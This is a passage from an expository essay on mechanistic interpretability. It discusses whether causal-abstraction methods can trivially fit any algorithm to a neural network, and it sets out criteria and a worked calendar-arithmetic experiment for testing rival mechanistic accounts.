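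We now replace that coordinate with the one from 4 + 1 + 9, so that one coordinate stands for "4 + 1 + 9" and the others still stand for "1 + 2 + 3". No real input produces this mixture, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations the map should turn it back into. We can choose activations that make the network output 8, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The network then appears to add the first two numbers first. To make it appear to add the last two first, we choose activations that lead to 11. For algorithms with many variables, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

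The two maps give the same network perfect accuracy for two different algorithms. In each case, whoever built the map worked out the answer to every swap in advance, as Blockhead's programmers did with its replies. Maps could reach perfect accuracy just as easily if the network used neither algorithm, so that accuracy is not evidence for either. If any map is allowed, saying that a network implements a particular algorithm is as empty as saying that it matches patterns in the wide sense.

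### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and it might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest picked out individual neurons, others were linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

One of their tasks presents two pairs of items and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that a small network trained on this task represented the comparisons within each pair in its early layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. So a claim about where a network represents something may depend on which maps the researcher allowed. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks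 with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The researchers also tested an algorithm on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in the second sentence as in the first.

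Only the larger models learned to do this task. Yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfectly accurate when the models were untrained. For the two smallest models, which never learned the task, the alignment was less accurate after training than before.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map helps explain them. Even a network with random weights preserves information about which names came in which order, and the map can learn to extract this information and convert the swapped coordinates into activations that lead to the right name. An untrained model can therefore score 100% after the swaps even though it cannot complete the original sentences.

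Training did change how complex the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. The accuracy of these simpler maps roughly followed the model's own performance. So training made the algorithm easier to find in the model, but the accuracy of the eight-layer map did not show this.

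Some maps also failed. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough. In another experiment, a map trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. But the maps in the main experiments worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they had not simply memorised the answer for each sentence.

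Researchers face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss anything that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Between these extremes, they have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two. The same problem came up earlier with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes but never settled on one.

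### A rock that runs a program

Philosophers reached a similar problem by thinking about rocks and walls. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a simple kind, one that moves through a fixed list of states. A traffic light, for example, turns green, amber, red and then green again. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, each slightly different from the last. If we label its first and fourth states "green", its second "amber" and its third "red", the rock has run the traffic light's program. John Searle made a related argument in 1992. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), he argued that the same physical states allow incompatible readings, so physics alone doesn't determine which program a system is running.

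David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also describes what a system would have done in other circumstances. For example, the traffic light would have turned red sooner if a pedestrian had pressed the button. The labels on the rock don't describe what would have happened if the rock had been in a different state. Chalmers also required the system to divide into parts that match the separate parts of the program's state, because a label for the state of a whole rock is too easy to invent.

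Interchange interventions seem to meet both demands, because they test what would happen if one variable had a different value and they assign separate coordinates to separate variables. But the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can meet these demands for any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem as an even stronger version of the older triviality arguments, although Sutter and colleagues don't make that connection.

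The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's argument, which applies even to a rock, because it covers only networks that are large enough and already give the right answers. But Sutter and colleagues' experiments are harder to dismiss than his argument. Putnam can label the rock's states only after seeing them, so his labels predict nothing, while Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on sentences that they had not used in training.

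### Two clerks

Geiger and colleagues accept the surprising conclusion, at least for a minimal sense of "implement". Anyone with a map under which every swap gives the predicted result can control the network in every way the algorithm describes, and it is hard to see what more a purely causal theory could require. But Geiger and colleagues don't think every true claim of this kind explains much.

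One of their examples is a small circuit with two parts for the task with two pairs. The first part checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. The second part computes the final answer from all four items. Neither part compares the second pair separately, so it would be odd to say that the circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the comparisons agree.

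With a suitable map, though, the office does implement that algorithm. Anna's note stands for the first comparison. The second comparison is "same" if Anna's "same" goes with Ben's "yes" or her "different" goes with his "no"; otherwise it is "different". This always gives the second comparison the right value. To set the first comparison to "same", we have to change Anna's note and tell Ben to look only at the second pair. The office then gives the answer the algorithm predicts, but only because we have given Ben a different job.

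Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction lacks a connection with behaviour we haven't yet observed. They doubt that we could ask for more than it provides if we wanted to account only for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and the tasks we care about are open-ended. They imagine a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can judge whether both pairs match or both don't. If she really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided that she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, we should conclude that she represents sameness only for certain things, or doesn't represent it at all.

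On this view, an algorithm explains a system if the system implements it in a way that lets new inputs fit into the same steps. Geiger and colleagues think this is more likely when the map between algorithm and system picks out states that are "native to how the system works". They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two others might be given the prices in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira.

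This answer deals well with the untrained Pythia models. If they used the algorithm for names, they should complete new sentences correctly, and they can't. The answer is less decisive for a trained model, because several algorithms may predict the same successes on new inputs. "Native" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on already knowing how the system works. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and networks, and from one set of tasks to another.

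They also play down the theorem's practical importance by pointing out that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find the required maps, even with powerful reversible networks. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first item, but the maps for the other algorithms were easy enough to find that they could mislead researchers.

### When several accounts fit

Even without exotic maps, a network may not have a single correct interpretation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that neither of the usual research strategies is therefore guaranteed to lead to a unique answer. Some researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, while others isolate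 a circuit and then interpret its parts.

Two different accounts of how a network reaches an answer can both be right. One may be a more detailed version of the other, as a longer description of how attention moves the information could be of "finds the state, then its capital". A network can also contain two routes to the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for the Dallas prompt. The difficulty arises when two accounts disagree about what a particular part does and there is no experimental evidence yet for one over the other. In that case, researchers shouldn't assume that the first circuit they find is the only possible explanation.

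Sun and Toneva therefore ask a more limited question: whether two networks share an interpretation, without identifying what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they make variants of the two networks by altering parts that don't affect how each does the task, then compare internal representations. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first. Their score, called congruity, is near 1 when the comparison can't distinguish the two networks and near 0 when it always can.

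They first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by comparing their answers.

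Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works in the same way. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

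The test does not avoid all the problems of interpretation. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had found. If those circuits were incomplete, the variants might not work like the originals. A high score also doesn't show which algorithm two networks share. And the test measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can convert one network's representations into the other's, so it depends on the same assumption about linearity as most work on causal abstraction.

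### Is linearity a principled limit?

The obvious way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps, and there are good reasons to do so. A rotation cannot look up an input's identity or calculate a separate answer for every swap, so the network has to do most of the computation. Attention and neuron layers also begin by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results, so they can easily use linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues add that they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a non-linear representation of a causal variable.

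But neural networks don't necessarily store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, one much larger than the other, so no rotation can put the two positions in separate coordinates. A researcher who allowed only rotations might wrongly conclude that such a network does not keep track of position.

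Researchers don't agree on what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as the small network for modular addition arranged its numbers. Sutter and colleagues list this as evidence of non-linear encoding, but Geiger and colleagues call it linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional, because the circle lies in a flat plane and someone could swap the whole plane at once. Whether a representation looks linear also depends on the choice of variables. A model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Later researchers found a linear representation when they described each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

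Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps were sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Other critics have argued that swapping a linear subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel route that the model does not normally use. Defenders of the method reply that this depends on how researchers evaluate the swap and what they mean by a cause.

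Requiring the map to be simple is a more general limit than requiring it to be linear, but we can't say in the abstract how many layers are too many. We can compare a trained model with an untrained one under the same kind of map. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a map with one or two layers was enough after training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate both before and after training, so its success was no evidence about what the model had learned. The linear map did much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, which is some evidence that training produced the variable in question, even if linearity has no special status.

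Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore stops claims about algorithms from being vacuous, because many of them will then fail. Passing this test doesn't make a claim true, and a claim that fails might have passed with a slightly richer map. Researchers who rely on linearity are making an empirical assumption about how networks store information. They also can't cite the success of their linear maps as proof that networks use only linear representations, since they never looked for any others.

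The experiments on state capitals are less exposed to this problem than experiments with trained maps. Zahedi and colleagues had no map to adjust when they copied the whole vector for Oakland into the run on Dallas. For their narrower edit, they chose the component for Texas because it read as "Texas", not because replacing it produced "Sacramento". The same kind of edit mostly failed at the last position in the sentence, though a map trained to produce the right capital might well have made it succeed.

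## What a mechanistic account must contain, and how to decide between rivals

Zahedi and colleagues chose what to replace before seeing the effect, which is one safeguard. An account of a mechanism needs several others, which a calendar question can illustrate. Suppose a model is asked "What day is 100 days after Tuesday?" and correctly answers "Thursday", since 100 days is 14 weeks and 2 days. The model might have worked out the remainder, 2, or it might have retrieved a stored answer.

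Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for calling an explanation mechanistic. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that are really in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could fail. A false account can meet all four conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee a good explanation. Work labelled "mechanistic" may not even meet these conditions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the word in four ways, ranging from the search for causal mechanisms to any work on interpreting AI.

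### What the account explains, and in what terms

A mechanistic account should name both the behaviour it explains and an alternative, such as a model answering "Thursday" rather than "Friday". Researchers who leave out the alternative may find the parts of the model that promote the names of days in general and mistake them for the parts that do the arithmetic to choose the day.

Behavioural experiments can help define what a mechanistic account must explain. Williams and colleagues think researchers undervalue these experiments because they see "behavioural" and "mechanistic" methods as opposites. Before looking inside the model, we would want to know whether it also gets 93 and 107 days right, whether it does worse with larger numbers, and whether its wrong answers are usually one day out.

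The account should also describe the parts without naming the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A researcher who reports finding "weekday-calculating neurons" has only renamed the behaviour, as Molière's doctor did. The researcher would explain more by reporting that some activations have seven possible states, move to the next state when the number of days goes up by one, and return to the starting state after seven steps. We can derive the answer "Thursday" from this description and an account of how later layers use those states.

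Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activations represent something, such as a remainder. The activations must carry information about the remainder, and the model must do worse when someone removes that information. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the remainder, for example by copying in the state for 5 so that the model treats 100 days as leaving a remainder of 5.

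An account can also cover too little of the computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads are only one part of how a model continues a repeated sequence. A complete account would also explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it turns attention to an earlier word into a prediction. Few studies explain everything from input to output, so researchers should at least state where their explanation begins and ends.

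### Predictions made before the test

Researchers should decide in advance which activations may stand for which variables and how complicated the map between them may be. Otherwise, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies, they can make almost any algorithm fit the model. The same problem can arise from more technical choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) criticises researchers' tendency to enlarge the set of features they use to describe a model's activations, or to let more features be active at once, without a clear reason. The extra features can improve the description of the activations while having little to do with the model's output.

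The account should predict how much an intervention will change the output, and in which direction. Damage to almost any important part will make some answers worse, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence. If certain activations represent the remainder, changing them to represent 5 instead of 2 should make the model answer "Sunday". The researchers should say beforehand how often they expect this to work.

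It isn't enough for a proposed circuit to give the same answers as the whole model. Suppose a model stores the answers to common questions and can also calculate them, but the circuit contains only the stored answers. The circuit and the model will agree on common questions. If we remove the stored answers from both, the circuit will fail while the model carries on. A test called completeness detects this by requiring

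|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set of parts K in the circuit, where C is the circuit, M is the model and F measures performance. Another test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can't always satisfy both tests while also matching the model's behaviour, and usually settle for an approximation.

Predicting a capable model's correct answers is easy, so an account should also predict its mistakes on new inputs. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a risky prediction in biology. In 1862 Charles Darwin saw an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Biologists found the moth more than forty years later.

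Biderman and colleagues recommend testing an account of a model on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts should fail. This guards against interpretations that hold only for the texts the researchers examined. For example, individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to stand for simple concepts partly because researchers had looked at a narrow range of text.

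### Baselines and coverage

Some methods find convincing structure in networks that have learned nothing. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which two popular methods gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe early probes that seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers should therefore also apply their method to an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the result comes from the inputs or the method itself.

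Researchers should also test a simpler rival explanation. For the calendar question, this might be a list of the most common answers. If the list predicts the model's successes and mistakes as well as division does, they have no reason yet to conclude that the model is dividing.

Finally, anyone proposing a mechanistic account should report what share of the model's behaviour it covers. Take questions such as "What day is 50 days after Tuesday?" With 1 to 999 days and seven starting days, there are 6,993 of them. An account that works only for numbers below 100 covers 693, or about 10%, although those may be most of the questions that people ask. Without such a figure, readers may take a few chosen successes as typical. The report should also state which models the account has been tested on. According to Biderman and colleagues, one study found that the general mechanisms behind several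 tasks were consistent across model sizes and stages of training, while the particular neurons involved kept changing. An account that depends on a particular neuron may therefore be true of only one model at one stage of training.

### When two accounts both pass

Two accounts may meet these requirements and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between such accounts by comparing their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

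One virtue of an explanation E is accuracy, defined as P(data | E), the probability that E gives to the results already observed. Suppose we ask a model ten calendar questions, and an account gives each of the model's actual answers a probability of 0.9. If we treat the answers as independent, the account gives all ten together a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If we generously read "it matched patterns" as making all seven days equally likely, that explanation gives the ten answers a probability of (1/7)¹⁰, about a hundred million times smaller.

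Another virtue, fruitfulness, is the same probability for results that were not available when someone proposed the explanation. An author can raise an explanation's accuracy by adjusting it to the data, but it is harder to raise its fruitfulness this way.

An explanation can also gain support by connecting several results. Suppose a damaged model has lost all seven answers about 100 days, one for each starting day. If each answer had its own entry and each entry had a one in ten chance of being damaged, the probability of losing all seven would be one in ten million. If all seven depended on a single part with the same chance of damage, it would be one in ten. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue co-explanation and measure it as

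log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))],

where x₁ to xₙ are the individual results.

Simplicity matters because anyone can explain an awkward result by adding an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small change to the explanation should increase

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity.

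Suppose an account gives the predicted day a probability of 0.9 and each of the other six days a probability of 1/60. The model, however, treats 30 days as four weeks, whatever the starting day. Adding an exception for 30 days would raise the probability of each of the model's wrong answers from 1/60 to 0.9, a gain of nearly 6 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. Over all seven starting days, the gain would be about 40 bits. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it is worth adding, but it would not be if it covered only one wrong answer.

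These calculations depend on how we measure complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure. They also find that existing methods do little to connect the circuits for different tasks or to derive general laws about networks. The virtues are therefore more useful for identifying a weak explanation than for ranking two good ones.

### How short a proof the explanation allows

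In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) combine accuracy and simplicity in one test. They use an explanation of a model to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy, then measure how much computation the proof needs. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum with little computation.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences establishes a model's accuracy without explaining how it works. They found a mechanism that made most of these checks unnecessary. The model's only attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, the largest number therefore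 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 62s combined.

The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. The researchers used this and other facts about the mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. Other proofs used more of the mechanism and were even shorter.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
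|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check nothing | 0 | 0% |

In its widest sense, "it matches patterns" is no more informative than the last row, because it doesn't rule out any wrong answers. If a model had memorised all the sequences separately, we would have to check every one.

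The guarantees weaken as the proofs get shorter because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't explain. If 100 unexplained parts each move a score up or down by 1 at random, their combined effect will typically be about 10, but the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can build up until the guarantee is worthless, even when the errors are small in practice. A poor guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that the proof overestimates the combined effect of small errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising, but say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees from it for much larger models.

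### A test for the calendar question

The table below gives predicted results for an illustrative experiment. The experimenters train a small transformer on questions that ask which day of the week falls a given number of days, from 001 to 999, after a given starting day. The model reads each number one digit at a time. The training data leaves out every number from 700 to 799 and the question about 75 days after Tuesday. It includes some other numbers with only one or two starting days.

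The model might answer in one of three ways.

- Stored answers. The model has a separate entry for each question in its training data.
- Substitution within coverage. The model has learned which numbers are interchangeable. If 100 days and 681 days after Monday both give Wednesday, it treats 100 and 681 alike. One shared starting day is enough, because numbers with different remainders never lead to the same day.
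- Computing the remainder. The model reads the digits from left to right and keeps the remainder after division by 7. For 100, the remainder is 1 after the first digit. It is then 3, because 10 is 7 + 3, and finally 2, because 30 is 28 + 2.

The experimenters have to leave a whole block of numbers out of the training data because a model can also swap parts of numbers. Since 720 and 20 leave the same remainder, a model could replace the "72" in 723 with "02" and use what it learned about 23. If no training number starts with 7, the model can't learn such a swap.

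The experimenters test the remainder directly by copying activations from "75 days after Friday" into the run on "100 days after Tuesday". Dividing 75 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, so the answer should change from "Thursday" to "Sunday".

| Test | Stored answers | Substitution within coverage | Computing the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare number with a new starting day | Right about 14% of the time, by guessing | Right if the question is covered | Right about as often as for common numbers |
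| 723 days after Tuesday | Right about 14% of the time | Right about 14% of the time | "Thursday" |
| Damage to a part | One answer is lost | Interchangeable numbers, such as 100 and 681, fail together | Damage to the step that updates the remainder affects numbers of every kind |
| Copying the remainder from "75 days after Friday" | No reason to expect "Sunday" | "Sunday" | "Sunday" |

The two questions start on different days because, if both had started on Tuesday, "Sunday" might have meant only that the experimenters had copied a finished answer. With Friday as the other starting day, the finished answer for 75 days later is "Wednesday", so copying it would not produce "Sunday". The training data leaves out 75 days after Tuesday because otherwise a model with stored answers could receive the number 75 from the other run and look up "Sunday".

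The swap can't distinguish substitution from division, because a model that treats 75 and 5 as interchangeable may have one internal state for both. The numbers from 700 to 799 are a better test, but failure on them would rule out only the left-to-right method. A model might instead have learned separately what each hundreds digit adds to the remainder, and it would fail because it had never learned the value for 7.

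Before running the test, the experimenters should decide which layers they may copy from, allow only linear maps, and state how many swaps they expect to succeed. If swaps succeed nearly as often in an untrained copy of the model, they should attribute the result to the map. The model may also use a mixture of methods, such as stored answers for 7, 30 and 100 days and division for the rest, in which case they should report how many questions each method covers.

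If the model did use the left-to-right method for every number, a compact proof could be very short. We would need to check 70 combinations of a remainder and the next digit, and 49 combinations of a remainder and a starting day, instead of 6,993 questions. We would then have to show that the rest of the network doesn't interfere.

### Does the explanation have to be a mechanism?

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. A few rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, but nobody has a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level. If a network's skill is more like playing Go, we may be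 able to give a brief description only of its architecture, training goal and learning rule.

That is a good reason not to assume that every ability has a simple mechanism. But the code may be short because it omits what we want to know. Much of what a trained network learns comes from its data, and the same code and data can lead to different mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which random variation in training split models near the threshold of acquiring an ability into groups that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. We couldn't tell from the code for our calendar model whether it had learned to divide.

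Studying training can explain things that are hard to understand from the finished model. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons in image classifiers that each responded to a particular class of picture. These neurons harmed the network's performance, although they had seemed an ideal place to start interpreting it. Later work explained them as leftovers from an early stage of training. Another study found that the complexity of the sentences in the training data affects whether a model learns grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. A developer who wanted a model to follow the rules could use that result without finding a circuit.

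Biderman and colleagues count mechanistic studies of how circuits form among the most promising work. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's overall error fairly well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. But Biderman and colleagues warn that someone could do this by fitting a curve to past results, without understanding what drives them.

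*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. On these axes, the trigonometric account of modular addition explains how the parts of a particular network produce its answers. A statistical theory might instead explain, without using trigonometry, why many different networks first memorise their examples and then generalise, but it would not explain why one network answered 17 instead of 25.

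Researchers can also combine these approaches. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used interventions to measure the effect of attention heads at four points between 100 and 100,000 training steps. By the last point, the heads with the strongest effects were mostly in the early and late layers.

For some purposes, it may be enough to know that a model succeeds, without knowing how. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that language models can test claims about what is possible, such as the claim that nobody could acquire a language without certain innate knowledge. If a model without that knowledge acquired a language from data like a child's, its success would count against the claim whatever its mechanism, though it wouldn't show that children learn the same way.

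None of these alternatives can settle whether a particular model matched patterns or calculated. If many models were trained on the same data and nearly all of them memorised, this one probably did too, but someone would still have to test it.

### Closed models, long answers and accounts nobody can follow

Outside researchers can usually test the leading commercial models only by sending them prompts. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that this is a legitimate scientific method that complements the study of model internals. We could ask a closed model which day falls 48,613 days after a Tuesday (a Sunday), then repeat the question with many other large numbers chosen at random. If its answers were consistently correct, it would be very unlikely that they had been stored. But we couldn't copy a remainder from one run to another, or always be sure that the system hadn't used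 a calculator. The company's own researchers could do these experiments, but outsiders would need enough access to check the results.

Reasoning models present a different difficulty because they do part of their work in the text they write. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes explanations based on reading this text, because such explanations concern the whole system rather than the network. But they accept that explaining the network alone may not be enough when a system runs it repeatedly or gives it tools. A 10,000-token answer takes about 10,000 forward passes, and a complete account would have to cover both the calculation in each pass and the information the text carries between passes.

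We can also edit the text a model writes. If it writes that 100 leaves a remainder of 2, we can change the 2 to a 5 and let it continue. An answer of "Sunday" would suggest that the model used the written number. "Thursday" would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used the number, or might have corrected the mistake.

Even with full access, the true account may be too large for anyone to grasp. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that existing methods are still far from explaining all of the models' behaviour and abilities. A model may also rely on concepts that people cannot translate into their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, but they offer this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true.

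A computer could check an account too large for anyone to understand. That might justify relying on the model for the questions the account covered, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how the model works. A simpler account may be more useful if its author states what it leaves out. For example, the account "the model keeps a remainder as it reads the digits" would be worth knowing even if it predicted only 90% of the answers and the other 10% depended on thousands of small effects.
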